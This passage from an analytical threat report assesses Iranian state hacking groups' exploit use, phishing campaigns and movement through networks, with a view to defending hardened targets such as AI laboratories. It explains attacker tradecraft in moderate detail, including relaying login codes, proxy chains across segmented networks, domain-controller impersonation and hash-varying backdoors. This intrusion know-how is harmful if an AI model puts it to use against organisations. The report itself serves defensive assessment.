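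Public evidence suggests that MuddyWater was among the later groups to exploit the flaw. SOC Prime, another security company, describes the group scanning the internet for the flaw on a large scale with Nuclei, a general-purpose scanner. A group with a secret exploit has good reason to use it sparingly, since every attempt may reveal it. MuddyWater may still have exploited the flaw in 2025, but no public evidence shows that it did.

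None of the three claims therefore establishes that an Iranian group discovered or bought a new flaw. They do not cover all Iranian hacking, however, and a careful group may have used a zero-day that nobody has traced to it. UNC1860, whose backdoors wait silently for contact, would be a plausible candidate. One firmly attributed case in which an Iranian group used a flaw before any public notice of it would change the finding, but showing that Iranian groups have a supply of zero-days would take much more evidence.

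### Quick use of other people's discoveries

Iranian groups are much better documented as users of known flaws than of zero-days. The work usually begins when a manufacturer releases a patch. Researchers compare the old and new software to see what changed, and before long somebody publishes a working exploit. The attackers adapt it, scan the internet for systems that still run the old version, and choose which ones to enter. They do not have to discover the flaw themselves, but they need organisation to do this quickly and on a large scale.

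Hive Pro (2026) lists ten products or product families that MuddyWater has targeted, and Rapid7 gives a partly overlapping list for the war that began in February. Rapid7 also ties a flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, to Void Manticore, the MOIS-linked group behind the Handala persona. Leaked internal records from APT35, analysed by DomainTools, document a wave of attacks on Microsoft Exchange email servers. The hackers used ProxyShell, a combination of flaws, to collect address lists and the contents of mailboxes.

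| Kind of system | Products | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Firewalls, proxies and remote-access gateways | Fortinet FortiOS and FortiProxy, Citrix NetScaler | MuddyWater |
| Remote support and device management | BeyondTrust, N-able N-central, Ivanti EPMM | MuddyWater |
| Email servers | Microsoft Exchange | APT35 |
| Email servers | SmarterMail | MuddyWater |
| Website software | PHP on Windows | Void Manticore |
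| Website software | Laravel Livewire, React Server Components | MuddyWater |
| AI and workflow tools | Langflow, n8n | MuddyWater |

These lists are better evidence of what the groups look for than of what they have broken into. Hive Pro claims only that MuddyWater targeted the products it lists. Rapid7's list mixes flaws under active attack with others that the company considers likely targets. The APT35 records are stronger evidence because they come from the attackers' own files.

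Many of the targeted products sit at the boundary of a network or control other machines. N-central, for example, lets a technician manage many computers from one place, and an intruder who takes it over may be able to do the same. MuddyWater seems to target whatever products a recent exploit works on, rather than specialising in one manufacturer's equipment as a team that did its own research into flaws might.

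It is harder to establish how quickly MuddyWater adopts public exploits. Ctrl-Alt-Intel's *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) examined infrastructure that the group had left open, and the summary in SecuriTricks' *MuddyWater Exposed* (2026) refers to "rapid adoption of public exploits" but gives no number of days. Hive Pro had Ivanti EPMM on its list by March 2026, so MuddyWater took at most about two months from the disclosure, and may have taken a few days.

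Exploiting newly disclosed flaws quickly is useful to attackers but doesn't show that they are a leading power. Chinese-linked groups used such flaws almost immediately in 2025, according to Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research team. After the Ivanti disclosure, Telekom Security saw many kinds of attackers use the exploit as soon as examples of it circulated. Once a working exploit is public, the remaining advantage comes from being better prepared to scan for vulnerable devices and sort the results.

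Iranian groups also try older flaws. The PHP flaw that Rapid7 ties to Void Manticore has an identifier from 2024, and SOC Prime reports that MuddyWater scanned for a FortiOS flaw with an identifier from the same year. Attackers keep trying such flaws because they keep finding organisations that have not patched them. An organisation still vulnerable to either one in 2026 has probably neglected its patches for a year or more.

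### A scan that included AI tools

A campaign from early 2026 best shows how this works in practice. *Multi-Stage Cyber Campaign Targeting Middle Eastern Critical Sectors* (2026), by Oasis Security, draws on files from a server the attackers controlled. Oasis judges their methods consistent with MuddyWater's, which is a weaker claim than attribution. SecuriTricks lists the same server address in its summary of Ctrl-Alt-Intel's investigation, so the two investigations probably describe the same activity and should not count as separate confirmation.

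The attackers scanned more than 12,000 internet-facing systems for at least five newly disclosed flaws. Two of these were in n8n, which automates routine office work by linking services, and Langflow, which people use to build applications on top of language models. The attackers then focused on a small number of organisations, mainly in aviation, energy and government in Egypt, Israel and the United Arab Emirates. They stole passport records, payroll data, credit card details and internal documents from an Egyptian aviation organisation. Oasis Security found about 200 files in the attackers' directories.

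There is little evidence that the flaws produced the theft. Oasis Security describes guessing passwords for Outlook's web login as a primary way in, and shows that it worked against an Egyptian firefighting company. For Langflow and n8n, it shows only large-scale scanning. The group had many recent exploits but still got much of its access by guessing passwords, which phishing-resistant login would have prevented.

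The AI tools on the list matter to a laboratory because software such as n8n and Langflow often stores the keys to the services it connects. An intruder who takes over one copy may be able to read a shared drive or a code repository as well. Researchers can set up such a tool for an afternoon's experiment and forget about it. MuddyWater seems to have included these tools because many organisations now run them, and after the scan it concentrated on aviation, energy and government organisations. The campaign is therefore not evidence that the group was looking for AI developers.

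Official warnings may come too late to help. Many organisations use CISA's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to be exploiting to decide what to patch first. CISA added the Langflow flaw on 21 May 2026, according to The Hacker News (2026), five weeks after Oasis Security published its account of the scanning. It added a BioTime flaw on 19 May 2025, more than 13 months after an exploit became public. CISA needs evidence of exploitation to list a flaw, so some organisations must be attacked first.

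### Days of exposure

Quick patching reduces the time attackers have to exploit a flaw. Let day 0 be when the manufacturer discloses the flaw and releases the patch. If attackers begin to use the flaw on day *e* and the organisation installs the patch on day *p*, its device is exposed to them for *p* − *e* days, or not at all if the patch comes first.

In the table, a fast group starts between day 1 and day 5. The last column covers a zero-day that attackers began using 30 days before disclosure. These starting dates are illustrative and do not come from measurements of Iranian groups.

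| Patch installed | Exploit used from day 1 | Exploit used from day 5 | Zero-day used from day −30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | 29 days open | 25 days open | 60 days open |
| Day 14 | 13 days open | 9 days open | 44 days open |
| Day 7 | 6 days open | 2 days open | 37 days open |
| Day 2 | 1 day open | 0 days open | 32 days open |

An organisation that patches after two weeks gives a fast group 9 to 13 days to find its unpatched systems, compared with at most one day if it patches after two days. If ten serious flaws affect its exposed systems in a year and the periods don't overlap, the two-week policy leaves some system open for 90 to 130 days, and the two-day policy for no more than ten.

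Faster patching helps much less against a zero-day. Moving the patch from day 14 to day 2 shortens the exposure from 44 days to 32, because most of it had passed before anyone could act. The Ivanti flaw could be an extreme example, since if exploitation began in August 2025, a customer who reacted on the day of disclosure had already been exposed for about six months. The German office therefore advised operators to assume that attackers had got in, even if they had patched that same day. The failure of the three zero-day claims is good news for defenders, because as long as Iranian groups wait for disclosure, how long a device stays exposed depends largely on how quickly defenders act.

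Attackers may get into a device that is vulnerable for only a day, and patching does not remove them. After the Ivanti disclosure, researchers at Palo Alto Networks saw attackers install dormant backdoors that would keep working after the victims patched, according to Telekom Security. An organisation that patches late therefore also has to search the device for signs of entry.

The arithmetic also applies to each device separately, so a laboratory that patches its main gateway within hours may still be exposed through a test server it hasn't patched for a year. Some devices can't be patched because their manufacturers no longer support them. In early 2026, American officials ordered federal civilian agencies to remove such edge devices, The Record reports. Charrier and colleagues recommend keeping an up-to-date inventory of all systems and separating VPNs and firewalls from the core of the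 network, so that taking over a gateway doesn't give an attacker access to the core.

### The verdict on exploits

On this test, Iranian groups fall below the level of a leading state. Their documented use of exploits is competent and broad, and it fits OC2 or OC3 on RAND's scale. The cases examined here do not establish that they have had even one zero-day of their own, whereas an OC4 operation might bring several and replace those it lost. Iran is very unlikely to use zero-days as China does. Whether it keeps one or two for an important target is much less certain, since the public evidence could easily miss them and a state can afford a cheap one.

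These groups would rarely get in through known flaws if a hardened target patches within two days and has a complete list of its devices, though they might get in through a forgotten server or a supplier that patches every two weeks. Exploits do not seem to be their favourite method. Software flaws are the most common way in across the intrusions that Google's Mandiant investigates, ahead of stolen credentials and phishing, but recent Iranian intrusions have most often begun with phishing.

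## Access through people: phishing and false identities

Patching within two days does not stop an employee from typing a password into a fake login page. Much Iranian hacking depends on this kind of deception, and the best-documented group using it is APT42, the IRGC group known for long personal approaches to its targets. Security researchers disagree about which operations belong to APT42. Fokker and Fernández Provecho list the phishing of Israeli academics in 2025 under APT35, while an Israeli government researcher told The Hacker News (2025) that a branch of APT42 carried it out. The disagreement has little bearing on how skilled the hackers are.

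### From research to a stolen login

APT42 begins by researching its target. According to Google's *Iranian backed group steps up phishing campaigns against Israel, U.S* (2024), the group uses marketing and social media tools to find personal email addresses, which may lack the protections of work accounts. It then makes failed login attempts or starts the account recovery process to learn which second login step the account requires. It also finds out where the target is, so that it can log in from the same location and look ordinary to the email provider.

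The hackers then adopt an identity that the target has reason to welcome. In 2024 they posed as the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, a think tank, using a real researcher's name with an email address that did not belong to the institute. They also posed as a journalist seeking comment on air strikes when they wrote to former Israeli military officials and an aerospace executive. UNC1549 uses the same kind of pretence when it sends false job offers to defence staff.

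The first messages often contain nothing harmful, so mail filters don't block them. The conversation can last for days or weeks, and the hackers may try to move it to WhatsApp, Signal or Telegram, where the employer's filter can't scan it. Eventually they propose a video call and send a link that leads to a fake login page, or they send a malicious file disguised as a document.

Once the hackers control an account, they often change its recovery address or create an app password, a separate password for older programs that can't handle a second login step. Either change gives them another way back into the account.

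### Why login codes fail and hardware keys hold

Suppose a professor follows a link to what looks like a Google login page and enters her password. The hackers receive it at once and use it on the real Google site. Google asks them for a code, so the fake page asks the professor for one. She reads it from her phone and types it in, and the hackers enter it on the real site before it expires. App codes usually change every 30 seconds, which is long enough. Google can't tell from the code that she typed it into a fake page. An approval prompt on her phone fails in the same way, because she is expecting one and taps yes.

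APT42 has kept improving its phishing tools. Google first saw the group use its main kit, a ready-made set of fake login pages, in January 2023. When the hackers found that some targets approved logins through phone prompts, they added prompts to the kit.

A hardware key, or a passkey stored on a phone or laptop, would keep the hackers from logging in through a fake page even if it completely deceived the professor. When she registers the key with a site, it creates a pair of linked numbers for that site alone, keeps the private number and gives the site the public one. At each login the site sends a random challenge, which the browser passes to the key along with the address of the page that is actually open. The key signs only for the address where she registered it, so the hackers can't use a fake page to get a signature that the real site would accept.

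A later Iranian phishing kit is consistent with this. Check Point Research's *Iranian Educated Manticore Targets Leading Tech Academics* (2025) lists 14 screens from the kit, including pages for text messages, emailed codes, authenticator apps and phone prompts, but none for a hardware key or a passkey.

Many accounts that accept a security key also accept weaker methods, such as a code or a recovery process for people who have lost the key. Hackers who have studied an account's settings will target whichever method is easiest to exploit, so the key gives full protection only if the owner or employer switches the weaker methods off. Google's Advanced Protection Program, a free scheme for people at high risk, disables app passwords for this reason.

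### The campaigns of 2025

The hackers began using the kit that Check Point Research examined in January 2025, and from then on registered more than 130 domains for it, which resolved to a dozen IP addresses. They began approaching leading Israeli computer scientists and security experts in mid-June, after Israel and Iran had gone to war. Fokker and Fernández Provecho describe a single operation from January to June, but the approaches to these experts had begun only about ten days before Check Point published its findings.

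The hackers posed as employees of security companies and asked for an online meeting, writing in polished English, probably with the help of AI. They also asked for the target's email address in advance so that the fake page could show it already filled in. The phishing kit recorded every keystroke, so the hackers got whatever the target typed, even if the target never submitted it.

Some targets noticed signs of deception. One email came from "Sara Noviminski" but was signed "Sarah Novominski". One professor refused a link because it asked for a password. Another target offered a genuine meeting link, but the hackers insisted on their own. People who notice a trick are more likely to report it than people who fall for it, so these cases may make the campaign look clumsier than it was. Check Point does not say how many academics fell victim, but it mentions that the group's long-running use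 of fake meeting invitations has compromised Israeli journalists' accounts.

At an assumed price of about $10 each, the 130 domains would cost $1,300, which a lone criminal could afford, but a criminal would find it much harder to justify spending hours persuading one professor, who may have nothing the criminal could sell. In one WhatsApp message, the hackers suggested meeting in Tel Aviv. Check Point thought this might be a way to hurry the target into an online meeting, but did not rule out something beyond hacking. The ability to send somebody to such a meeting would be closer to RAND's OC4, which includes human intelligence, but an invitation alone is very weak evidence that Iran has it.

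SpearSpecter, a second campaign, targeted senior defence and government officials. The Israel National Digital Agency detected it in early September 2025 and believed it was continuing when The Hacker News reported on it in November. The hackers invited officials to prestigious conferences or arranged important meetings, and on WhatsApp they impersonated people the officials knew. They also approached the officials' relatives, which put more pressure on the officials.

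The hackers sent some targets to a fake meeting page that collected their passwords. When they wanted lasting access, the link led to a file disguised as a PDF, which installed a backdoor named TAMECAT. It runs mostly in memory, so it leaves little on the disk for investigators to find. It can copy Outlook mailboxes and browser data and take a screenshot every 15 seconds. APT42 had used TAMECAT repeatedly before, so the software was not new, although Ynet's *New Iranian cyber campaign targets Israeli officials with deep social engineering* calls the campaign unprecedented. The Hacker News does not report how many officials the hackers deceived.

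CTech's *Iran expands digital offensive against Israeli leadership* reports that two Israeli security agencies said in a joint statement that they had identified hundreds of attempted Iranian cyberattacks in a year against senior figures in government, defence, the media and academia. The hackers concentrated on private Google accounts and on Telegram and WhatsApp, according to JNS's *Israel sees surge in Iranian cyberattacks aimed at government, defense figures, media*. The number of attempts shows that the hackers are persistent, but we can't judge their skill from it without knowing how many attempts succeeded.

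### A presidential campaign and an FBI director

The hacking of Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign is a better test because prosecutors described what the hackers obtained. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three IRGC Cyber Actors Indicted for ‘Hack-and-Leak’ Operation* alleges that, starting in about May 2024, three IRGC employees broke into personal accounts of people linked to the campaign, including officials. No court has tested these allegations.

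The hackers appear to have reached the campaign through a former informal adviser. According to CyberScoop, prosecutors say that around 23 May the hackers tried and failed to log in to the adviser's email account, which prompted the provider to issue a recovery code. They then got in and used the account to compromise a campaign official's personal account. They stole campaign documents, including material on possible vice-presidential candidates, from an official and offered them to journalists. They also sent stolen material to three people they believed were connected with the Biden campaign, none of whom replied.

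Many other attempts failed. Fortune (2024) reported that Microsoft found the same hackers could not log in to a former presidential candidate's account. Google saw APT42 target the personal accounts of about a dozen people linked to the two campaigns in May and June, and blocked numerous logins. It also saw the group get into one political consultant's Gmail account.

If the consultant was among that dozen, the hackers succeeded with about one person in 12. At that rate, hackers who targeted 50 people would have a 99% chance of getting into at least one account if the attempts were independent (1 − (11/12)^50 ≈ 0.99). A rate based on one success is very uncertain, but even if the true rate were one in 50, the chance would be 64%. So even an organisation whose staff usually recognise a trick can expect a determined group to deceive somebody.

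The Justice Department's account describes break-ins to personal accounts but none to the campaign's own servers. The public record shows no breach of a hardened system, and the hackers did not need one because campaign documents were in a less protected inbox.

The second case is even weaker evidence of skill. On 27 March 2026 the Handala persona published photographs, a résumé and emails from a personal account of Kash Patel, the director of the FBI. *Iran-linked hackers claim breach of FBI director's personal email* (Reuters, 2026) reports that a Justice Department official confirmed the breach, and it dates a sample of the emails to between 2010 and 2019. The FBI said the material was historical and included no government information, according to *Pro-Iranian hackers claim they breached FBI Director Kash Patel’s personal email* (Tucker, Associated Press, 2026).

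Nobody has established publicly how or when the hackers got in. According to reports from December 2024, the FBI had told Patel, who was not yet its director, that Iranian hackers had targeted him, so the theft may be much older than the leak. Hindustan Times' *What was revealed in the Kash Patel email leak?* reports that the address matches one that appeared in earlier data breaches. If Patel had reused an old password, the hackers might not have needed to deceive anyone. The case therefore should not count as a phishing success, and it was not a breach of the FBI.

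The leaked material could still help with a later deception. Bloomberg Government's *Patel Photos, Emails Among Details Leaked by Pro-Iran Group* (2026) describes travel details, exchanges with letting agents, and correspondence with relatives and colleagues. An attacker impersonating one of these correspondents would have years of messages to copy.

### Whether deception is a separate kind of skill

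Iran's weak record on zero-days may understate its hackers' abilities, because deceiving people takes a different skill. An older article in The Daily Swig, a security news site, argued that Iranian hackers make up in social engineering for what they lack in technical sophistication. Patches and firewalls protect machines from intruders, but a deceived employee hands over access that the machines are supposed to accept. A hacker posing convincingly as a journalist could therefore breach an organisation with excellent software defences.

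Microsoft describes one subgroup of Mint Sandstorm, its name for these hackers, as technically and operationally mature, and says the subgroup has sent phishing messages from genuine accounts it had compromised. The hackers also seem willing to spend years on a small number of people. According to Courthouse News, prosecutors say the three indicted men compromised the accounts of at least nine prominent people, including a former deputy director of the CIA, between July 2021 and May 2024, or about one every four months.

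But the argument conflates two kinds of defence, which the table lists separately. Patching doesn't protect against a fake login page, but phishing-resistant login does, even if the page fools the user.

| Defence | Fake login page | Malicious file |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt patching | No effect | Little effect if the victim opens the file willingly |
| Codes by text message or app | Fails if the hackers relay the code in time | Fails if they take over a session that is already open |
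| Blocking logins from unusual places | Often fails, because APT42 imitates the target's location | Fails if the hackers work through the victim's own machine |
| Hardware key or passkey, weaker methods off | Stops the theft of the login | Does not protect a session that is already open |
| Limits on which programs a laptop can run | No effect | Can stop the file from installing anything |

The malicious file is the more serious problem for a hardened target. According to Fokker and Fernández Provecho, TAMECAT can steal session cookies, the data that keeps a browser logged in. With the right cookie, hackers may be able to take over an open session. However, they must first get a program running on the laptop, where monitoring software could detect it, while the employer has no way to detect a fake page on somebody's private phone.

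Skill at deception is also weaker evidence of state-level capability than it seems. APT42 does more research, is more patient and maintains its tools better than the lone professional in RAND's OC2 category, but a well-funded criminal group could match most of this if the reward were large enough.

### What a stolen account opens

A personal inbox gives the hackers old messages, contacts and any work documents its owner has sent home. It may also let them reset the passwords of other services that use the same address. Often its greatest value is that the hackers can write to people who trust its owner. Check Point Research's *Iranian Spear-Phishing Operation Targets Former Israeli and US High-Ranking Officials* (2022) describes hackers who took over inboxes and continued existing email conversations. The usual advice to check the sender's address doesn't help then, because the address is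 genuine.

A work account can give an attacker much more access, depending on how the employer has set it up. In an extreme case, the U.S. Department of Justice charged four Iranians over phishing campaigns that allegedly compromised more than 200,000 employee accounts at one victim. The defendants also allegedly took over an administrator's email account at a defence contractor, and administrators can often create accounts or change other people's access. An organisation that loses 200,000 accounts almost certainly did not require hardware keys, so the case shows what phishing can do to a large employer but is much weaker evidence of what it can do to a hardened one.

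Hackers breached an American county official's account in 2024, but Microsoft found that they reached no other accounts through it, according to Arab News' *Microsoft researchers report Iran hackers targeting US officials before election* (2024). Where each sensitive system requires its own key or a colleague's approval, a stolen staff login may open little more than email and shared documents.

### How far deception gets them

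Iranian state hackers have a much stronger record of deceiving people than of using exploits. Given a few months and a free choice of targets, APT42 would very probably get into some employees' personal accounts at almost any organisation. It would also have a good chance of taking over work accounts wherever staff log in with codes. Its work looks like a good OC3 operation with the patience that state backing allows.

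A fake login page should fail against an organisation that requires hardware keys and has disabled other login methods. None of the cases here shows Iranian hackers defeating that defence. A case in which they did, even by tricking a help desk into replacing a lost key, would considerably raise the estimate of their ability. For now, the most likely ways around it are a private account that holds work documents and a backdoor on an employee's laptop. The backdoor is the greater danger to anything more valuable than email, but its usefulness depends on how far the hackers can move from that laptop into other systems.

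## Skill after entry: moving through a network and staying there

An employee's laptop rarely holds the files that matter most, so intruders who have installed a backdoor on one still have to reach other machines, keep their access when defenders try to remove them, and get into the part of the network where those files are stored. Even a criminal gang can usually spread through an ordinary company's network, so the best evidence of Iranian groups' skill at this stage is how close they have come to systems that their victims deliberately isolated from the rest of the network.

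### Lemon Sandstorm and the infrastructure operator

The most detailed case is Lemon Sandstorm's campaign against an unnamed operator of critical infrastructure in the Middle East, which lasted from at least May 2023 to February 2025. The security company Fortinet linked the intrusion to the group because the methods and some of the servers matched the group's earlier operations. The Hacker News (2025) lists the campaign's phases, drawing on Fortinet's report.

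| Period | Length | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 to 29 April 2024 | 11½ months | Logged in to the VPN with stolen passwords and installed three backdoors |
| 30 April to 22 November 2024 | Nearly 7 months | Added a fourth backdoor, copied selected emails and reached the virtualisation systems |
| 23 November to 13 December 2024 | 3 weeks | Installed two more backdoors as the victim tried to contain the intrusion |
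| From 14 December 2024 | About 2 months | Tried to get back in after the victim had removed it |

The group got in with working passwords, so it needed no software flaw. It then planted web shells, hidden pages that run an intruder's commands, on internet-facing servers. It moved between machines with Remote Desktop and PsExec, two ordinary Windows administration tools, according to CXO Insight Middle East's *Prolonged cyber-attack on Middle East Infrastructure detected by FortiGuard* (2025).

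Its most valuable gain was probably access to the virtualisation systems. Companies often run dozens of servers as software on a few shared physical machines, and an intruder who controls those machines may be able to copy a server's disk without logging in to the server. But the only theft The Hacker News describes is of emails.

Seven of the group's own tools first appeared between August 2023 and November 2024, about one every two months. One collected passwords from a Windows machine's memory. Another hid in Microsoft's web server software and read the address of the group's control server from text files on Google Docs, a site that few companies block. The group also used free software and SystemBC, a program that criminals often install before ransomware. None of these tools is remarkable by itself, but the steady supply is more impressive because somebody had to keep writing new ones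 for as long as the intrusion lasted.

Fortinet concluded that several people did most of the work by hand, on a consistent schedule. Nobody outside the group knows how many there were, but three people working full time for 21 months would have put in a little over five person-years. That is roughly the effort of an OC3 operation on RAND's scale, which takes ten people six months. An OC4 operation takes 100 person-years. To match that, the group would have needed about 57 people for the whole period, which seems far too many for what it did.

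### Crossing internal boundaries

CXO Insight Middle East reports that the operator had divided its network thoroughly and tightly controlled its operational technology (OT), the part of the network that runs industrial equipment. The group got past several of the internal boundaries with proxies, programs that relay someone else's traffic. For example, firewalls might let office computers connect to the servers, and the servers to a maintenance network, but block office computers from connecting to the maintenance network directly. An intruder with a proxy in each place can pass instructions from one to the next using only connections that the firewalls allow. In the later stages, Lemon Sandstorm regularly chained four proxy tools.

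The group studied the industrial (OT) network extensively and broke into a segment containing systems next to it, but Fortinet found no evidence that the group entered the OT network. Press accounts differ. Daily News Egypt's *Mideast infrastructure hit by advanced, 2-year cyber-espionage attack* reports that the hackers kept access to both the office and OT networks, while CXO Insight Middle East writes only that investigators confirmed no disruption to OT systems. The Hacker News is the most precise of the three because it distinguishes the OT network from the systems next to it, and its version is probably right.

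Fortinet's finding is uncertain, though. The investigators saw signs that the group may have had access as early as May 2021, three and a half years before the victim began to contain it. Few organisations keep detailed logs for that long, so any record of an early intrusion into the OT network might have been gone by the time they looked.

The case shows that segmentation alone does not stop a patient Iranian group from crossing a large network, although the most restricted boundary seems to have held against a group that was interested in what was behind it. It is unclear how hard the group tried to cross that boundary. Fortinet suspected that it was preparing access for later use, which would have given it good reason to leave the industrial controllers alone until it needed them.

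The operator was also not a fully hardened target. Stolen passwords would not have been enough to enter a VPN that required hardware keys. After the intrusion, Fortinet recommended multifactor login for VPN accounts, which hints that the operator had none. Its monitoring was probably weak too, since about 18 months passed between the first known login and the first attempts at containment. If the intruders had faced even a 1% chance of discovery each day, their chance of lasting that long would have been below 0.4% (0.99^558 ≈ 0.004). Exceptional stealth is a less likely explanation because the group used web shells and well-known free software.

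The group did much worse once the victim was looking for it. During the three weeks of containment, it still installed new backdoors and moved further into important parts of the network, so it had either prepared for eviction or could improvise quickly. After its removal, it tried known flaws in the BioTime attendance software and phished 11 employees for their Microsoft 365 passwords, but the victim detected and blocked these attempts. This is a small sample, but it suggests that the group stayed so long largely because the victim wasn't watching for it.

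Segmentation has also limited the damage from other countries' hackers. The Dutch military and general intelligence services investigated an intrusion in which hackers entered a defence research network through a firewall and copied a list of user accounts (MIVD and AIVD, 2024). The damage was limited because the defence ministry had separated this network from its wider ones.

In 2013 Iranian hackers got into the US Navy's unclassified intranet, and the Navy needed months to clear them out. Staying that long in the network of such a large and well-funded organisation took persistence. But the Navy keeps its secrets on separate classified networks, so a long stay on the unclassified one is very weak evidence that the hackers could have reached the classified ones.

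### UNC1549 and the supplier route

UNC1549 has attacked companies closer to a hardened target. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes break-ins at aerospace, aviation and defence organisations that Mandiant had investigated since mid-2024. The group again sent false job offers, but it also got in through suppliers. El-Banna and colleagues consider the supplier route particularly useful against well-protected organisations, because a defence contractor may spend heavily on security while its smaller partners do not.

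Suppose an engineering firm maintains software for an aircraft manufacturer. The manufacturer gives the firm's staff a virtual desktop, which runs on a computer inside its network and is meant to allow only a few approved programs. If UNC1549 steals a login from the firm, it can open the desktop, break out of those restrictions and reach the underlying computer or neighbouring parts of the network without attacking the manufacturer's own gateway.

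From there the group looks for people with more access. It has searched old emails in compromised mailboxes for genuine password-reset requests, then imitated them in messages to IT administrators. It has also connected to machines where someone was already logged in and used the open browser sessions, which a hardware key does not prevent. It installed a screenshot tool on the computers of employees who handled sensitive data and those with administrative rights.

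UNC1549's most powerful technique is to imitate a domain controller, one of the servers that hold the login records for an entire Windows network. Domain controllers regularly copy these records to each other, so the group receives a copy and can work out passwords from it, including those of administrators. To get the necessary rights, the group sometimes reset a domain controller's own password, which usually broke the server and caused an outage. In a closely watched network, such an outage should prompt security staff to investigate long before the group could copy a terabyte of data.

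UNC1549 is much more careful in other parts of its work. It planted backdoors that stayed quiet for months and used them to return after a victim had tried to remove the group. Security software often recognises a malicious file by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Every program Mandiant recovered from the later stages of these intrusions had a different hash, even when the same backdoor was on two machines at one victim, so defenders could not use the hash of one copy to find another. UNC1549 also signed some of its programs with legitimate certificates, which can make them look trustworthy.

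The group has kept up this standard during the war. Check Point Research found Nimbus Manticore, another name for UNC1549 (The Hacker News, 2025), using a new backdoor and at least two valid signing certificates. The group had also altered a Zoom installer so that the backdoor's installation blended into the normal one, which required close study of the original installer.

It is less clear how much UNC1549 stole. In one example, investigators saw connections from the group's encrypted tunnels to shared drives but couldn't confirm what it had taken, because the group had not gathered the files in one place first and the victim had switched off the logging that records who opens which file. The loss may have been large, but even a large theft would be weak evidence of what the group could steal from a hardened target, which would log access to its files.

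### UNC1860 and access for other groups

UNC1860's engineering is better than its choice of entry points. *UNC1860 and the Temple of Oats* (Shulman, Mimran and colleagues, 2024) reports that the group gets in opportunistically, through vulnerable internet-facing servers. One of its toolkits exploits a Microsoft SharePoint flaw with a 2019 identifier, which an organisation that patches promptly would have fixed years ago.

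UNC1860 is much harder to deal with after entry. Its backdoors listen for incoming connections, so defenders can't find them by searching their logs for a control server's address. The instructions can come from a VPN in the victim's country, from another victim or from elsewhere in the same network. The traffic is encrypted, so recording it doesn't reveal the commands. The one drawback of this design is that the attackers must be able to reach the machine running the backdoor. If they can't reach it directly from the internet, they need a relay on another machine, which one of UNC1860's tools provides.

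The group reworked an antivirus driver to protect its own files from modification. A driver runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a mistake can crash the whole computer. Shulman and colleagues think the use of drivers shows that the group knows Windows and its victims' machines in detail. The group also has a tool that can stop Windows from recording events and later restart the recording. Few criminals would need work of this quality, though a well-funded gang could hire people capable of it.

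UNC1860 also built two graphical control programs that would let someone unfamiliar with a victim's network work inside it. Mandiant believes the group made them for other teams. Mandiant also found organisations that both UNC1860 and suspected APT34 hackers had compromised, with UNC1860 arriving first in some and second in others. Other published reports link the same activity to destructive attacks on Albania in 2022 and Israel in 2023, but Mandiant could not independently confirm that UNC1860 had provided access for them.

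The control programs make a handover between groups more plausible in an attack on an important target. The shared victims are weaker evidence, because both groups spy on governments and telecoms companies in the same region and would sometimes break into the same organisation without coordinating.

### The claims of 2026

If true, hackers' own announcements since the war began would completely change the assessment. In March 2026 a group calling itself APT Iran claimed to have stolen data from Lockheed Martin, including blueprints of the F-35 fighter. Cybersecurity Dive cites researchers at the security company Flashpoint as saying the group asked more than $598 million for the data. Lockheed Martin told Cyber Daily that there was "no evidence indicating these reports are accurate" (*F-35 hacked?*, 2026), and the Pentagon declined to comment on its networks.

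A company's denial doesn't prove that no breach occurred, since the company may not have found the intrusion yet and has obvious reasons to play one down. But the public sale also makes the claim less credible. An intelligence service with the F-35's blueprints would have good reason to study them quietly or trade them with a friendly government, while advertising them at a price almost nobody could pay mainly attracts publicity.

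The Handala persona made a separate claim against Lockheed Martin in the same week. It published the names, home addresses and telephone numbers of 28 senior engineers, along with copies of several American passports, according to Aktuálně.cz's *Nečekaný íránský úder. Hackeři zasáhli amerického obra, má dodat F-35 pro Česko*. It also gave the engineers 48 hours to leave Israel and threatened their homes with missiles, Cyber Daily reports. Aktuálně.cz writes that the hackers had broken into the engineers' personal and work accounts, but the company's statement in *Will Iran try to hack the FBI?* (Combs, 2026) did not confirm any compromise. The published details endanger the engineers, but they are not evidence that anyone reached the aircraft designs, because they could have come from a private mailbox, a recruiter or a travel agency.

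On 26 March Handala announced that a breach of the FBI was coming soon and that the bureau's security would prove to be a joke. The next day it published material from Kash Patel's old personal email account, not from the FBI's systems. This gap between claim and result is a reason to discount the persona's other announcements.

Combs reports that American authorities hold Handala responsible in court filings for one of its larger attacks, on Stryker, a medical technology company with more than 50,000 employees. The group can therefore harm a very large company. However, the filings only confirm who attacked Stryker, and a group can harm a company's operations without access to its best-guarded files.

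Two other reports concern public bodies rather than companies with strong defences. MEAWW's *Israeli researchers link Iranian hackers to disruptive cyberattack on Los Angeles transit* cites a claim by Gambit Security, an Israeli company, that hackers took at least 700 gigabytes of emails, backups and files from Los Angeles County's transit authority. The link to Iran is Gambit's own claim. Vicens (2026), in *Exclusive-Iran-linked hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats to jails*, has better evidence, because jail officials gave interviews and Reuters reviewed the stolen data. An Iran-linked group took records of inmates in several states and sent bomb threats to jails from tablets issued to inmates. The intrusion was real and its effects were frightening, but those tablets are much less protected than the most closely guarded parts of a network.

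### Looking for a counterexample

A convincing counterexample would be a confirmed theft from a system that the victim had separated from its office network, restricted to a few people and monitored closely. None of the cases above qualifies, though two come close in different ways.

The Mabna Institute, the contractor whose members the United States has charged, is the best candidate for an Iranian group that can steal data in large volumes. According to *DOJ charges 17 Iranians in cybertheft campaign* (DiMolfetta, 2026), prosecutors allege that its hackers stole 31.5 terabytes of academic data and broke into email accounts at American agencies and companies. If the allegation is true, Iranian hackers have already copied as much data out of victims' networks as they would need to copy to steal a frontier model's weights, which run to terabytes.

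However, the hackers took the data from many places. If it all came from the 144 American universities in the charges, each lost about 220 gigabytes on average, which would take half an hour to download over an unrestricted connection of one gigabit per second. Universities also let anyone with a valid login download a lot of academic material. The hackers needed many stolen logins and considerable organisation, but probably did not have to cross a guarded internal boundary.

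UNC1549 comes closer, judging by the quality of its targets. An intruder with a domain administrator's password can usually open any shared drive in that Windows network, so if the victims kept their aircraft designs on one, the group could very probably have read them. Designs in a separate network with its own accounts would have been harder to reach, because the stolen password would not have worked there.

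The lack of a confirmed case should lower the estimate of Iran's ability only moderately, because a defence company that loses its designs has strong reasons not to announce it. The lack is still evidence, because investigators have followed several of these groups through their victims' networks in detail and found that they stole emails and passwords far more often than anything from a closely guarded system.

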